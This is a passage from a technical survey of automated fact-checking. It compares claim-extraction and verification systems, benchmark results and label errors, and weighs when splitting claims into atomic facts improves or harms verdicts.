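VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable elements in the answers but produced only about 60 facts that the text did not entail. DnD missed 8% but produced about 3,000 such facts. Measuring only entailment would favor VeriScore, even though it leaves out much more of what a fact-checker needs to see.

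Much of VeriScore's loss occurs before it splits a sentence into claims. It returned nothing for about a third of the sentences that people had marked as containing a factual claim, a side effect of its design, because *VERISCORE* (2024) set out to extract only verifiable claims. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore's developers had criticised SAFE for a relevance check that discards too many verifiable claims. The version of SAFE that Metropolitansky and Larson describe only splits and rewrites, so its 87.4% result may overstate the full system's performance.

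Cautious extraction does not have to reduce coverage this much. Claimify's entailment rate was not statistically significantly different from VeriScore's, and its coverage was much higher. SAFE covered as much as Claimify but also extracted most opinions and generalities as facts. Claimify's coverage figure excludes the ambiguous sentences it discards.

Liu and colleagues also measured entailment in their 2026 test of whether facts made sense alone. They used 200 GPT-4 answers from LongFact, a dataset with subjects from business to virology. All three systems used Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, to split the answers into facts. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, a model from a different developer, then each judged every fact.

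| System | Facts | Entailed (Qwen3.5 / GLM-5) | Self-contained (Qwen3.5 / GLM-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% / 98.1% | 95.4% / 94.2% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% / 90.6% | 91.3% / 92.4% |

VeriScore trades some faithfulness for context, because it sometimes adds context that is not in the text. On ChatGPT biographies, all three systems had entailment rates above 99% under both judges, so biographies are too easy a test to distinguish good extractors from mediocre ones.

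Liu and colleagues did not measure coverage. A system that skipped every difficult sentence could score well on both of their checks.

### When a model grades the extraction

In the 2025 comparison, GPT-4o graded facts that GPT-4o had extracted. A grader that shares the extractor's knowledge may also miss its errors. For example, one answer mentioned the Curiosity rover but not NASA, and the extracted fact called it "NASA's Curiosity rover". GPT-4o accepted the fact, presumably because the rover does belong to NASA.

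This was one of the five disagreements that Metropolitansky and Larson found among 80 facts. GPT-4o wrongly accepted three facts and rejected two correct ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the average entailment rates are probably about right. A judge that errs on 6% of facts is too inaccurate to distinguish a rate of 99.0% from one of 99.2%, but DnD's ten-point deficit is much more likely to be real.

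The coverage labels looked better, with 25 of 806 disputed, but in 24 of those cases GPT-4o had marked a missing element as covered. For instance, it labelled the claim that music can stimulate the release of dopamine as covered by "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical", although music might release only other chemicals. The true coverage is therefore probably a little lower than the table shows. These mistakes favour extractors that split claims too far, because the labels give credit for the separate pieces even though the link between them is lost.

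The list of elements used to detect losses such as a missing attribution can be faulty too. Metropolitansky and Larson found problems in four of the 80 lists they reviewed. In one of the four, GPT-4o left out an attribution, which is the Einstein example in the table of errors.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Three annotators decided which sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on whether a sentence was checkable in 81% of cases, and the element-level results cover only those sentences.

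A second judge from another developer helps, but two judges can report similar error rates while objecting to different facts. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of facts on which the judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For VeriScore's 3,567 facts from biographies, κ was only 0.26, although the judges agreed on about 99% of them. Nearly every fact was fine, so two judges who approved almost everything at random would agree almost as often. The reported rates imply that Qwen3.5 rejected about 14 facts and GLM-5 about 31, and that only about six were the same. On the LongFact answers, κ for entailment was higher, between 0.54 and 0.70. Such judges are better at ranking extractors than at finding the individual bad facts.

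### What people find when they look

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) checked an extractor by hand. Their system checks AI answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts those answers cite. Gemini 3 Flash splits each segment of an answer, usually about a sentence, into atomic facts, with up to 2,000 characters of the preceding text as context.

They examined 120 random segments and found problems in 11:

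- five facts had drifted slightly from the original meaning
- three segments were not fully split
- two facts contained an unresolved reference
- one segment produced an uninformative fact

The reviewers found no invented facts in the sample of 120 segments, but an extractor could invent something in up to about 2.5% of segments without a case appearing in a sample of that size. Segments in the dataset had four facts on average, so if each problem affected one fact, about 2% of the facts were faulty. Kartáč and colleagues judged most of the problems minor and found that these had little effect on the final scores. An extractor of this quality is more likely to change a meaning slightly than to invent a fact.

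Liu and colleagues investigated why TriQua had rejected 50 short claims that both the benchmark's label and a direct check without splitting accepted. The cause was extraction in four cases, an overly strict verifier in 20, and a flaw in the original claim in 23. Reviewing rejected claims cannot reveal omissions or silent corrections, because those errors lead to wrong approvals.

### Scoring extraction without a large judge

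Large judge models are too expensive to run on every fact, so some researchers train small models or write rules instead. Huang scores an extraction on three measures:

- *Completeness* is the probability that all the facts joined together entail the original text.
- *Correctness* is the share of facts that the original text entails.
- *Semantic entropy* measures how little the facts overlap.

For the last measure, a program groups facts whenever one entails another and calculates

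−Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*),

where *P*(*C*) is the share of facts in group *C*. In the Ruiz example, "The 18 patients withdrew because of cough" entails "18 patients withdrew", so the five facts form four groups. With natural logarithms, the result is 1.33. Five unrelated facts would score 1.61, and an unsplit sentence would score 0. The measure thus discourages duplication and under-splitting, but it also penalises a harmless overlap that shows exactly where the Ruiz summary went wrong.

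All three measures are necessary. In Huang's test, Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest semantic entropy, 2.62, because it produced many unrelated statements, and its correctness was 11%. Huang also used the measures as rewards to train an extractor with 780 million parameters, which reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness. Qwen3 32B, which is about forty times larger, reached 95.7% completeness and 94.8% correctness.

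These scores are less impressive than they look. The test texts contain only 1.5 atomic facts on average, so most need little or no splitting. The small extractor had the same completeness and almost the same correctness before the reward training as after it. The grader is a small classifier that scored 99% on examples made by the same process as its training data, but only 72% on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test where comparable models reach 92% to 94%. For correctness, its negative training examples were facts from elsewhere, not subtle distortions of the text, so it had little training in detecting when an extracted fact omits a word like "most" or "if".

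Better scores on these measures did not produce better verdicts. Huang tried seven verifiers on a collection of fact-checking tests, and all seven were less accurate with the small extractor's facts than with the original claims. The best verifier fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the drop to the rule that a claim fails if any of its facts fails.

FactLens, a benchmark by Mitra and colleagues (2025), compares automatic scores with human annotations, which addresses the weakness in Huang's grader. According to Liu and colleagues, the benchmark's measures include atomicity, sufficiency, fabrication and redundancy. These cover most of the errors in the table.

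### Repairing a bad split

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, go a step further and try to fix faulty extractions. A program checks three things without a judge model:

- *Entity preservation*: the share of names, dates and numbers in the sentence that appear in at least one fact.
- *Atomicity violations*: the share of facts in which a grammar parser finds a second clause.
- *Repetition*: the share of facts that nearly duplicate another, according to a model that turns sentences into numbers and compares them.

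If the facts fail, *rule repair* splits them at the clause boundary, adds a missing name or number, or deletes a duplicate. If problems remain, *self-repair* sends the original model a list of them to correct in one attempt.

The checks are easy to run and understand, but they mostly don't measure meaning. "61 patients withdrew" and "18 patients reported fewer attacks" would score full marks for preserving the numbers in the Ruiz summary. Dropping a "not" would not change the entity score either. The parser is fairly reliable at its narrower task. In a manual review of 200 outputs, 94% of the violations it flagged were real, and it found 90% of the violations present.

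Rule repair cut Qwen3 8B's atomicity violations from 8.7% to 4.0% on a benchmark of 100 social-media-style sentences, but Tran and colleagues built that benchmark with the same splitting logic as the repair. On 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and 1,000 news items, the repair lowered no model's violation rate by as much as 0.2 percentage points, and it made one model very slightly worse.

Self-repair had larger effects in both directions. On the news items, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's entity preservation from 84% to nearly 100% but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 95% to 90%. In about 4% of the cases from the social-media benchmark, it made the splitting worse. For example, a model that had correctly separated the size of a vaccine trial from its result joined them again during repair as "The vaccine, which was tested on 3,200 volunteers, reduced symptoms by 35%". Tran and colleagues therefore skip self-repair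 when the facts already pass.

Researchers also score extractions by their similarity in meaning to a reference split. This is fairer than counting shared words, but the reference can be worse than the extraction. For example, Wikipedia editors often begin the second half of a split sentence with "she" or "he", so an extractor that correctly writes out the name loses points. When people compared 82 pairs of extractions, the similarity score matched the majority's judgment in 45 cases and a word-overlap score matched it in 34. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

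Tran and colleagues also tested whether their extraction improves fact-checking. Qwen3 8B did the splitting, and a version trained to recognise entailment gave the verdicts:

| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

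The comparison between the two ways of splitting is more useful, and the examples suggest why CREDENCE did better. With the FActScore prompt, the model dropped "1,000" from "1,000 years" and turned "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief. The CREDENCE prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep numbers and reporting verbs.

The 26-point gain over no splitting on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, needs more caution. Of the 188 claims, 124 are false, so a program that rejected everything would score 66%, well above the 54% for unsplit claims. Only 12% of the claims contain a conjunction that joins separate assertions, so splitting at conjunctions can explain at most 12 of the 26 points. Tran and colleagues also give two incompatible rules for combining verdicts, one in which the majority decides and one in which a single refuted fact is enough to reject the claim. The second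 rule would reject more claims, which tends to raise accuracy on a dataset where two thirds are false.

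## Judging whether the evidence supports a fact

The support check for fact 5 of the Ruiz summary has four steps:

1. *Select evidence.* A search of the source for the withdrawals finds "Eighteen withdrew, most of them because of cough."
2. *Pair it with the fact.* The verifier receives this sentence together with "The 18 patients withdrew because of cough."
3. *Assign a label.* The choices are supported, contradicted and not stated. Reading "most" as "not all", the verifier chooses contradicted.
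4. *Record the reason.* The system stores the label, the passage and a short explanation, such as "The source gives cough as the reason for most of the 18, not all."

Many test sets merge "contradicted" and "not stated" into a single label, "unsupported". This simplifies scoring, but a reviewer needs to know which one applies. The reviewer can check a contradiction by reading the conflicting passage, but has to search the source again to confirm that a fact is not stated.

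### Why "not stated" is hard to establish

One passage can be enough to support or contradict a fact, but "not stated" is a judgement about the whole source. If an extractor invents "The trial took place in Madrid", a reader can easily confirm that the four-sentence Ruiz source gives no location. But in a 200-page report, a search tool might return five passages that don't mention Madrid and miss a sixth that names a hospital there. A checker given only those five passages would label the fact "not stated" because the search missed the sixth.

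Verifiers seem to be less accurate on long sources. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker that combines the answers of three models. Its balanced accuracy was 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more. One of the three models, used alone, fell from 80.2% to 74.7%. The short and long sources came from different mixes of datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

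Support can also depend on several passages. The Ruiz source supports the fact "More than half of the patients who joined the trial reported fewer attacks", but to confirm this, a verifier must compare the 61 patients in the third sentence with the 120 in the first. A verifier that reads one sentence at a time would wrongly label the fact "not stated".

A later sentence can also correct what an earlier one seemed to say, as in the imagined recount of the Ruiz patients. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives a real example, in which a summary of an interview says that experts reject airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond the airlines' control. The expert in the interview says, "I believe those are in their control." But he then adds, "Weather, I understand", and criticises the airlines only over labour, so the summary is wrong about the weather.

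### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, applies one to every pairing of a source sentence with a summary sentence. This takes little compute, but it is less reliable for facts whose support is spread over several sentences. The better of SummaC's two versions scored 67.9% in Tang and colleagues' tests, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

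HallDetect, the checker by Oukelmoun and colleagues, compares each claim with stretches of the source of different lengths. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, which gives up to 31 overlapping windows. An entailment model with 435 million parameters then reads the claim with each window *k*, and the score is

score(*c*) = max *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*).

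The two maximums can come from different windows. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news article about a light-rail extension, using made-up probabilities:

| Claim | Strongest support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
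| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The article contradicts the claim about the mayor, who said the extension would shorten commutes. It doesn't mention parking. HallDetect has no label for claims the source doesn't mention, so a reader has to infer this from the two low probabilities. The contradiction probability of 0.21 comes from a sentence about bus routes. Taking the highest value from 31 windows makes it more likely that an irrelevant sentence will score as a contradiction, which may be one reason for HallDetect's false alarms.

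HallDetect detected unfaithful news summaries with an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which of three language models extracted the claims. When two of those models judged the summaries directly, Gemma 2 scored 0.59 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.32. All three were small models compressed to run on a home computer, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's best F1 was 0.36, and only 22% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with MiniCheck, its closest rival, and call this the most important next experiment.

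### Small checkers trained on artificial errors

A classifier trained specifically for fact-checking needs many examples of subtle errors, and human-labelled ones are scarce. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 create them for MiniCheck. One of their two methods works as follows:

1. A language model splits a human-written claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
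3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
4. It writes another version with one sentence left out. If GPT-4 confirms that the remaining sentences no longer support the fact, this gives an unsupported example.

For the fact that more than half of the Ruiz patients improved, the two sentences could be "The trial enrolled 120 patients" and "61 patients reported fewer attacks". One document then supports the claim, while a nearly identical one doesn't. A model can't learn to distinguish these cases by how plausible the claim sounds, so it has to read the evidence. The other method starts with real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time.

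Tang and colleagues trained models on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Their best model, MiniCheck, has 770 million parameters and scored 74.7%, almost as high as GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But MiniCheck accepts a claim only if a single document supports it, so it can miss support split between two documents unless someone joins them first.

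*Verifying the Verifiers* introduced ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model with extra training on claims that connect facts from several Wikipedia articles. On Hover, a test that requires this kind of reasoning, ClearCheck had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 81.0, compared with 74.9 for a later, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. On ordinary claims the two were about equal.

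MiniCheck gives a verdict without a reason. Newer training sets are designed to teach models to show their evidence. For example, *InFi-Check* (2026) contains 15,660 training examples and links each sentence of a claim to the source sentences that support it.

Other models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that scored 78.1% this way on the current version of Tang and colleagues' benchmark, while a version without the reasoning scored 57.5%. But ClearCheck, which can answer with or without reasoning, did equally well both ways, so the benefit may be specific to very small models or to how they are trained.

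*ThinknCheck* also reports a large lead over the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on SciFact, 64.7% to 50.0%. That comparison looks unreliable, because a model would score 50.0% by giving every claim the same answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for MiniCheck on a small, filtered set of SciFact claims.

### Guiding a language model through the check

The simplest way to use a large language model as a verifier is to give it the source and the fact and ask for a verdict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, adding nine worked examples, three for each label, raised the scores of all but one of the language models. The best model, OpenAI's o1, improved its score from 85.4 to 88.7.

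*CLATTER* prescribes the steps of the reasoning instead. In a single response, the model has to:

1. *Split* the claim into sub-claims that together mean the same as the original.
2. *Attribute* each sub-claim by finding a passage that supports or contradicts it, if there is one.
3. *Judge* each sub-claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and accept the whole claim only if every sub-claim is entailed.

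The paper compares this with simply asking for a verdict, using eight models and three sets of claims written by language models. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the four models trained to reason and 1.9 points for the other four. o4-mini improved most on answers from search engines, from 73.2% to 80.2%. But all four non-reasoning models did worse on summaries of dialogue, where Qwen-Plus lost 7.2 points.

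In a smaller test, splitting claims alone did not improve accuracy on average. Accuracy was 74.1% with the simple question, 75.0% after adding the three labels, and 76.4% after requiring evidence for each sub-claim. Requiring evidence therefore seems to matter more than splitting.

Two of the researchers also read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ on 40 claims. With the guided steps, the models identified the right evidence for at least 97% of sub-claims, up from about 70%. Part of this increase comes from the instruction itself, because the researchers also counted a failure when a model used the right passage without mentioning it. The share of correct labels, which is better evidence of an improvement, rose from 85% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 90% to 99% for QwQ.

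### Current standings on LLM-AggreFact

Researchers still usually compare verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues. It now combines eleven datasets with 29,320 test claims, mostly written by language models and all labelled by people. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added after the MiniCheck paper appeared. A system's score is its average balanced accuracy across the eleven datasets.

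*Decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, held the top five places on the leaderboard in November 2026. The table shows the leaderboard's six highest averages on 15 November, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded them, and their own result for GauntletScore. It also shows the two datasets on which these systems did worst.

| System | Developer | Average | AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | ExpertQA (expert questions) |
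|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% | 65.5% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% | 63.9% | 60.2% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 77.8% | 67.8% | 60.1% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its code and the identities of its component models secret, but they have published its predictions, so others can check the score. GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max is meaningless, because AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, and a different verdict on one of them would change a system's average by 0.08 points.

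Models with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model, on the same 495 claims. The claims came from the benchmark's development set, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 28. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93.

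Do Rosario and Atef also tried a compromise in which Astra rechecked the claims that Jev judged with low confidence. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and was about as accurate as Astra alone, but it still accepted 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending Astra a random selection of the same size worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was not a useful guide to which verdicts to recheck.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in the test data

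A verifier can also lose points for being right. *Verifying the Verifiers* looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others:

1. Four large language models judged each example and explained their verdicts.
2. When a verdict differed from the human label, three further prompts tested whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound.
3. If an explanation passed all three tests, two of the researchers read the example, which took about four minutes on average.

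They read 344 examples this way. The label was wrong in 117, the right answer was debatable in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. In one debatable case, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't know this could reasonably have called the claim unsupported. Other debatable cases depended on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports "1,000".

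The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the 159 debatable examples to a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining examples form ClearFacts, with 897 supported and 693 unsupported claims. About 16% of the original examples were mislabeled or debatable, but the researchers warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because a filter had already removed many unclear statements and the sample was balanced between the two labels.

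Cleaning the data moved the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine verifiers, behind o1 and two open reasoning models that it had previously beaten. The audit also helps to explain the low scores on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA, since some of the errors that verifiers supposedly miss in these datasets are probably not errors. The number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample.

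The method is biased because it only examines labels that at least one of the four models disputed. If all four share an annotator's mistake, the wrong label stays. Each correction also moves a label towards one of these models' verdicts, which probably favours similar models. The paper leaves the four out of its rankings, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them.

The same selection explains why o1 scored lower on GrayFacts than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, a result the paper calls unintuitive. An example could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had disagreed with its original label, and the paper scores models against those original labels, so strong models were bound to do badly.

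### Verifiers that answer from memory

A language model may judge a fact using what it learned in training instead of the source. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims without any evidence. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half and reached a verdict on the rest.

Accuracy scores hardly reveal this habit, because the source usually supports well-known true claims anyway. The risk of error is greatest when a fact is true but missing from the source, or when the source contradicts what the model learned in training.

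In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) remove evidence to test whether a verifier relies on it. The verifier judges a claim and cites the sentences it used. A program deletes those sentences and runs the verifier again, repeating this for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the verifier should answer that it doesn't have enough information. In one case, Llama 3 8B accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the supporting sentence, the model accepted the claim again and cited an irrelevant sentence.

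The table shows results for claims about Wikipedia articles. The last two columns give accuracy after the deletions as a share of the accuracy in the second column, so lower is better.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | Retained after one deletion | Retained after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
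| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with and without evidence | 95.7% | 1% | under 1% |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem, because the article may still contain other sentences that support the claim. The figures after four deletions are a better measure. Ordinary training on fact-checking examples produced the most accurate model, but also the one that relied on the evidence least by far. Answering from memory may not fully explain this, because every claim in training came with enough evidence to settle it, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer.

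To fix this, Deng and colleagues train models on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it. In the version without evidence, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. This nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on claims about climate change was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. The models in these tests are all small or old, and the results may not hold for the largest current ones.

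Every verifier needs some knowledge from outside the source, such as that H₂O is water and perhaps that the Red Devils are Manchester United. But it should not use outside knowledge to supply facts about water or the club that are missing from the source.

### When one model extracts and verifies

When the same model extracts facts and checks them, it can also repeat an error that comes from what it remembers from training. GPT-4o added "NASA's" to a mention of the Curiosity rover and then approved the addition. It could make the same mistake in a support check if the source never mentioned NASA.

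Suppose an extractor adds an unsupported detail to 20 of every 1,000 facts. A verifier that misses a fifth of such errors would accept four of them. If the verifier has learned the same falsehood as the extractor in every case, it would accept all 20.

Oukelmoun and colleagues give the final judgement to a separate entailment model partly for this reason, citing research that language models favour text resembling their own. Separating the two jobs plausibly helps, but their experiments don't isolate the effect.

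Different verifiers make different mistakes. Jev and Astra disagreed on 75 of Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims, with Jev right on 41 and Astra on 34. Agreement between models is some evidence that their verdict is correct. Two of GauntletScore's component models, from different companies, both labeled 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence, and 98.7% of those labels were correct. These were probably the easier claims, though, and models trained on much the same web pages can still learn the same falsehoods.

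### What the error rates mean for human review

Most facts in a typical summary are supported, so even a good verifier can produce more false alarms than real finds. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 facts are unsupported, and that a verifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Supported facts | 48 | 912 | 960 |
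| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who reads only the 80 flagged facts, instead of all 1,000, finds 32 of the 40 errors. The other 48 flagged facts are correct, so automatically deleting or rewriting every flagged fact would be a mistake.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. Averaged over the LLM-AggreFact datasets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 18.1% of supported ones. At those rates, it would flag about 205 of the 1,000 facts, and only 31 of them would be real errors. On AggreFact-CNN, its false-alarm rate is 5%, but it catches only 58% of unsupported claims, so it would find 23 of the 40 errors. Labeling errors in the datasets distort these rates somewhat.

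Requiring two verifiers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If a second verifier had the same error rates as the one in the table and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 26 of the 32 real errors the first one caught and only two of its 48 false alarms. Fourteen errors would go unnoticed instead of eight. Real verifiers' mistakes overlap more than this. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly flagged 17.5% of supported claims, compared with 20.3% for its strictest model alone, and caught 77.5% of unsupported claims, compared with 79.5%.

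Reviewers with little time can start with the contradicted facts, because each comes with a passage they can read in seconds. Facts labelled "not stated" take longer, because reviewers have to search the source again. The passed facts need checking too, but a small sample is not enough. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 920 passed facts would include none of the eight missed errors about 40% of the time.

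## When splitting improves the verdict and when it harms it

A verifier can also judge a sentence or short summary whole, in a single call and without the risk that an extractor distorts it. Splitting is worth the extra work if it makes the overall verdict more accurate or shows a reviewer where the error is. Most experiments measure only the accuracy of the verdict.

### What splitting gains and what it loses

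The main argument for splitting is that a small error is easier to see on its own. Four of the five facts in the Ruiz summary match the source, so a verifier that reads the summary whole may accept it despite the one error. Magomere and colleagues reviewed their trained splitter's failures and found that when it left a statement with several parts whole, the verifier tended to accept the statement on evidence for only some of those parts.

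Splitting also allows a separate search for each fact. In a long report, a search for the whole Ruiz summary might return passages about the trial's leader and size, while a search for "18 patients withdrew because of cough" should return the passage about withdrawals.

Splitting can also harm the verdict by removing the link between two facts. Suppose an extractor turns "18 withdrew because of cough" into "18 patients withdrew" and "Some patients had a cough". The source supports both facts, so the check misses the original error, which was in the word "because". Each fact also needs its own verdict and often its own search, which costs money and adds chances for error.

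Those chances multiply. Suppose a verifier judges 95% of single facts correctly, its mistakes are independent, and a text passes only if all its facts pass. For a correct text with five facts, the chance that all five verdicts are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the verifier wrongly rejects 23% of such texts. With ten facts, it rejects 40%.

The overall verdict is right much more often for incorrect texts. If one of the five facts is unsupported, the text wrongly passes only if the verifier misses that fact and raises no false alarm about the other four. The chance is 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%, so the verdict is right 96% of the time, though sometimes for the wrong reason. The average of 77% and 96% is 87%, so a verifier that reads whole texts only has to be right 87% of the time to do as well.

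A verifier's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads one passage, it may get several facts wrong together, so errors compound less than they would if they were independent. But the asymmetry remains under this strict rule, so splitting mostly harms correct texts.

### Early doubts

In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested splitting on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark they had built for MiniCheck. They divided each claim into facts, typically two to four, and accepted the claim only if the document supported every one. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, to 75.6%. Two older checkers gained just over a point, another lost 3.3, and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4. The cost of running GPT-4 on the test rose from $107 to $212. Because splitting multiplied costs by two to four without consistently improving accuracy, they advised against it until it brought a clear improvement. However,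 their benchmark supplies a document with every claim, so they could not test whether splitting helps a search find the right document.

Other researchers had reported gains from splitting, and Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tried to explain the disagreement in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They took Wikipedia claims, political claims, and answers by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and split them with the prompts from VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore. They searched for evidence separately for each fact. The verifier scored each fact between 0 and 1, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its scores was above 0.5. This is less strict than rejecting a text for a single failed fact. For comparison, they also searched for evidence and judged each text without splitting it.

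The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the datasets. AlignScore is an older entailment model.

| Text | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck 7B | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck 7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
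| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. The evidence for harm is stronger. MiniCheck lost up to nine points on the Wikipedia claims, which it already handled well. The gains are only about two points, and most start from scores not far above chance. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's F1 rose by about 20 points, but its balanced accuracy hardly changed, so it was probably just accepting more answers.

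They describe the trade-off with a formula. Let *A*(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the unsplit text and *A*(fact) its accuracy on the simpler facts. Let *e* be the chance of an error from one search, and *E* the combined chance of an error from the splitting and all the separate searches. Then

gain = *A*(fact) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

With made-up values of *e* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.15, a weak verifier that improves from 65% on whole texts to 85% on facts gains about 10 points, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72 and 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62. A strong verifier that improves only from 88% to 92% loses about 5 points. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E* or *e*, so the formula explains the pattern but cannot predict whether a particular system will benefit from splitting.

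### How many pieces are too many

The same paper has a more direct test of how finely to split. Hu and colleagues joined between one and nine annotated sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o divide each combination into an exact number of pieces. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Sentences in the text | Unsplit | 3 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
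| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

For a single sentence, each extra piece tended to make the verdict worse. For nine sentences, splitting into six pieces worked best, and splitting into nine was no better than not splitting at all. The best pieces were therefore about a sentence long or longer, much larger than the atomic facts FActScore produces, which number about four per sentence. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers often do not perform best on the smallest facts.

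Another of their tests is less convincing. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that preceded them, and splitting then raised MiniCheck's score by up to one point. But they kept each claim's original label, even though an added sentence might be unsupported, and every method scored around 56%.

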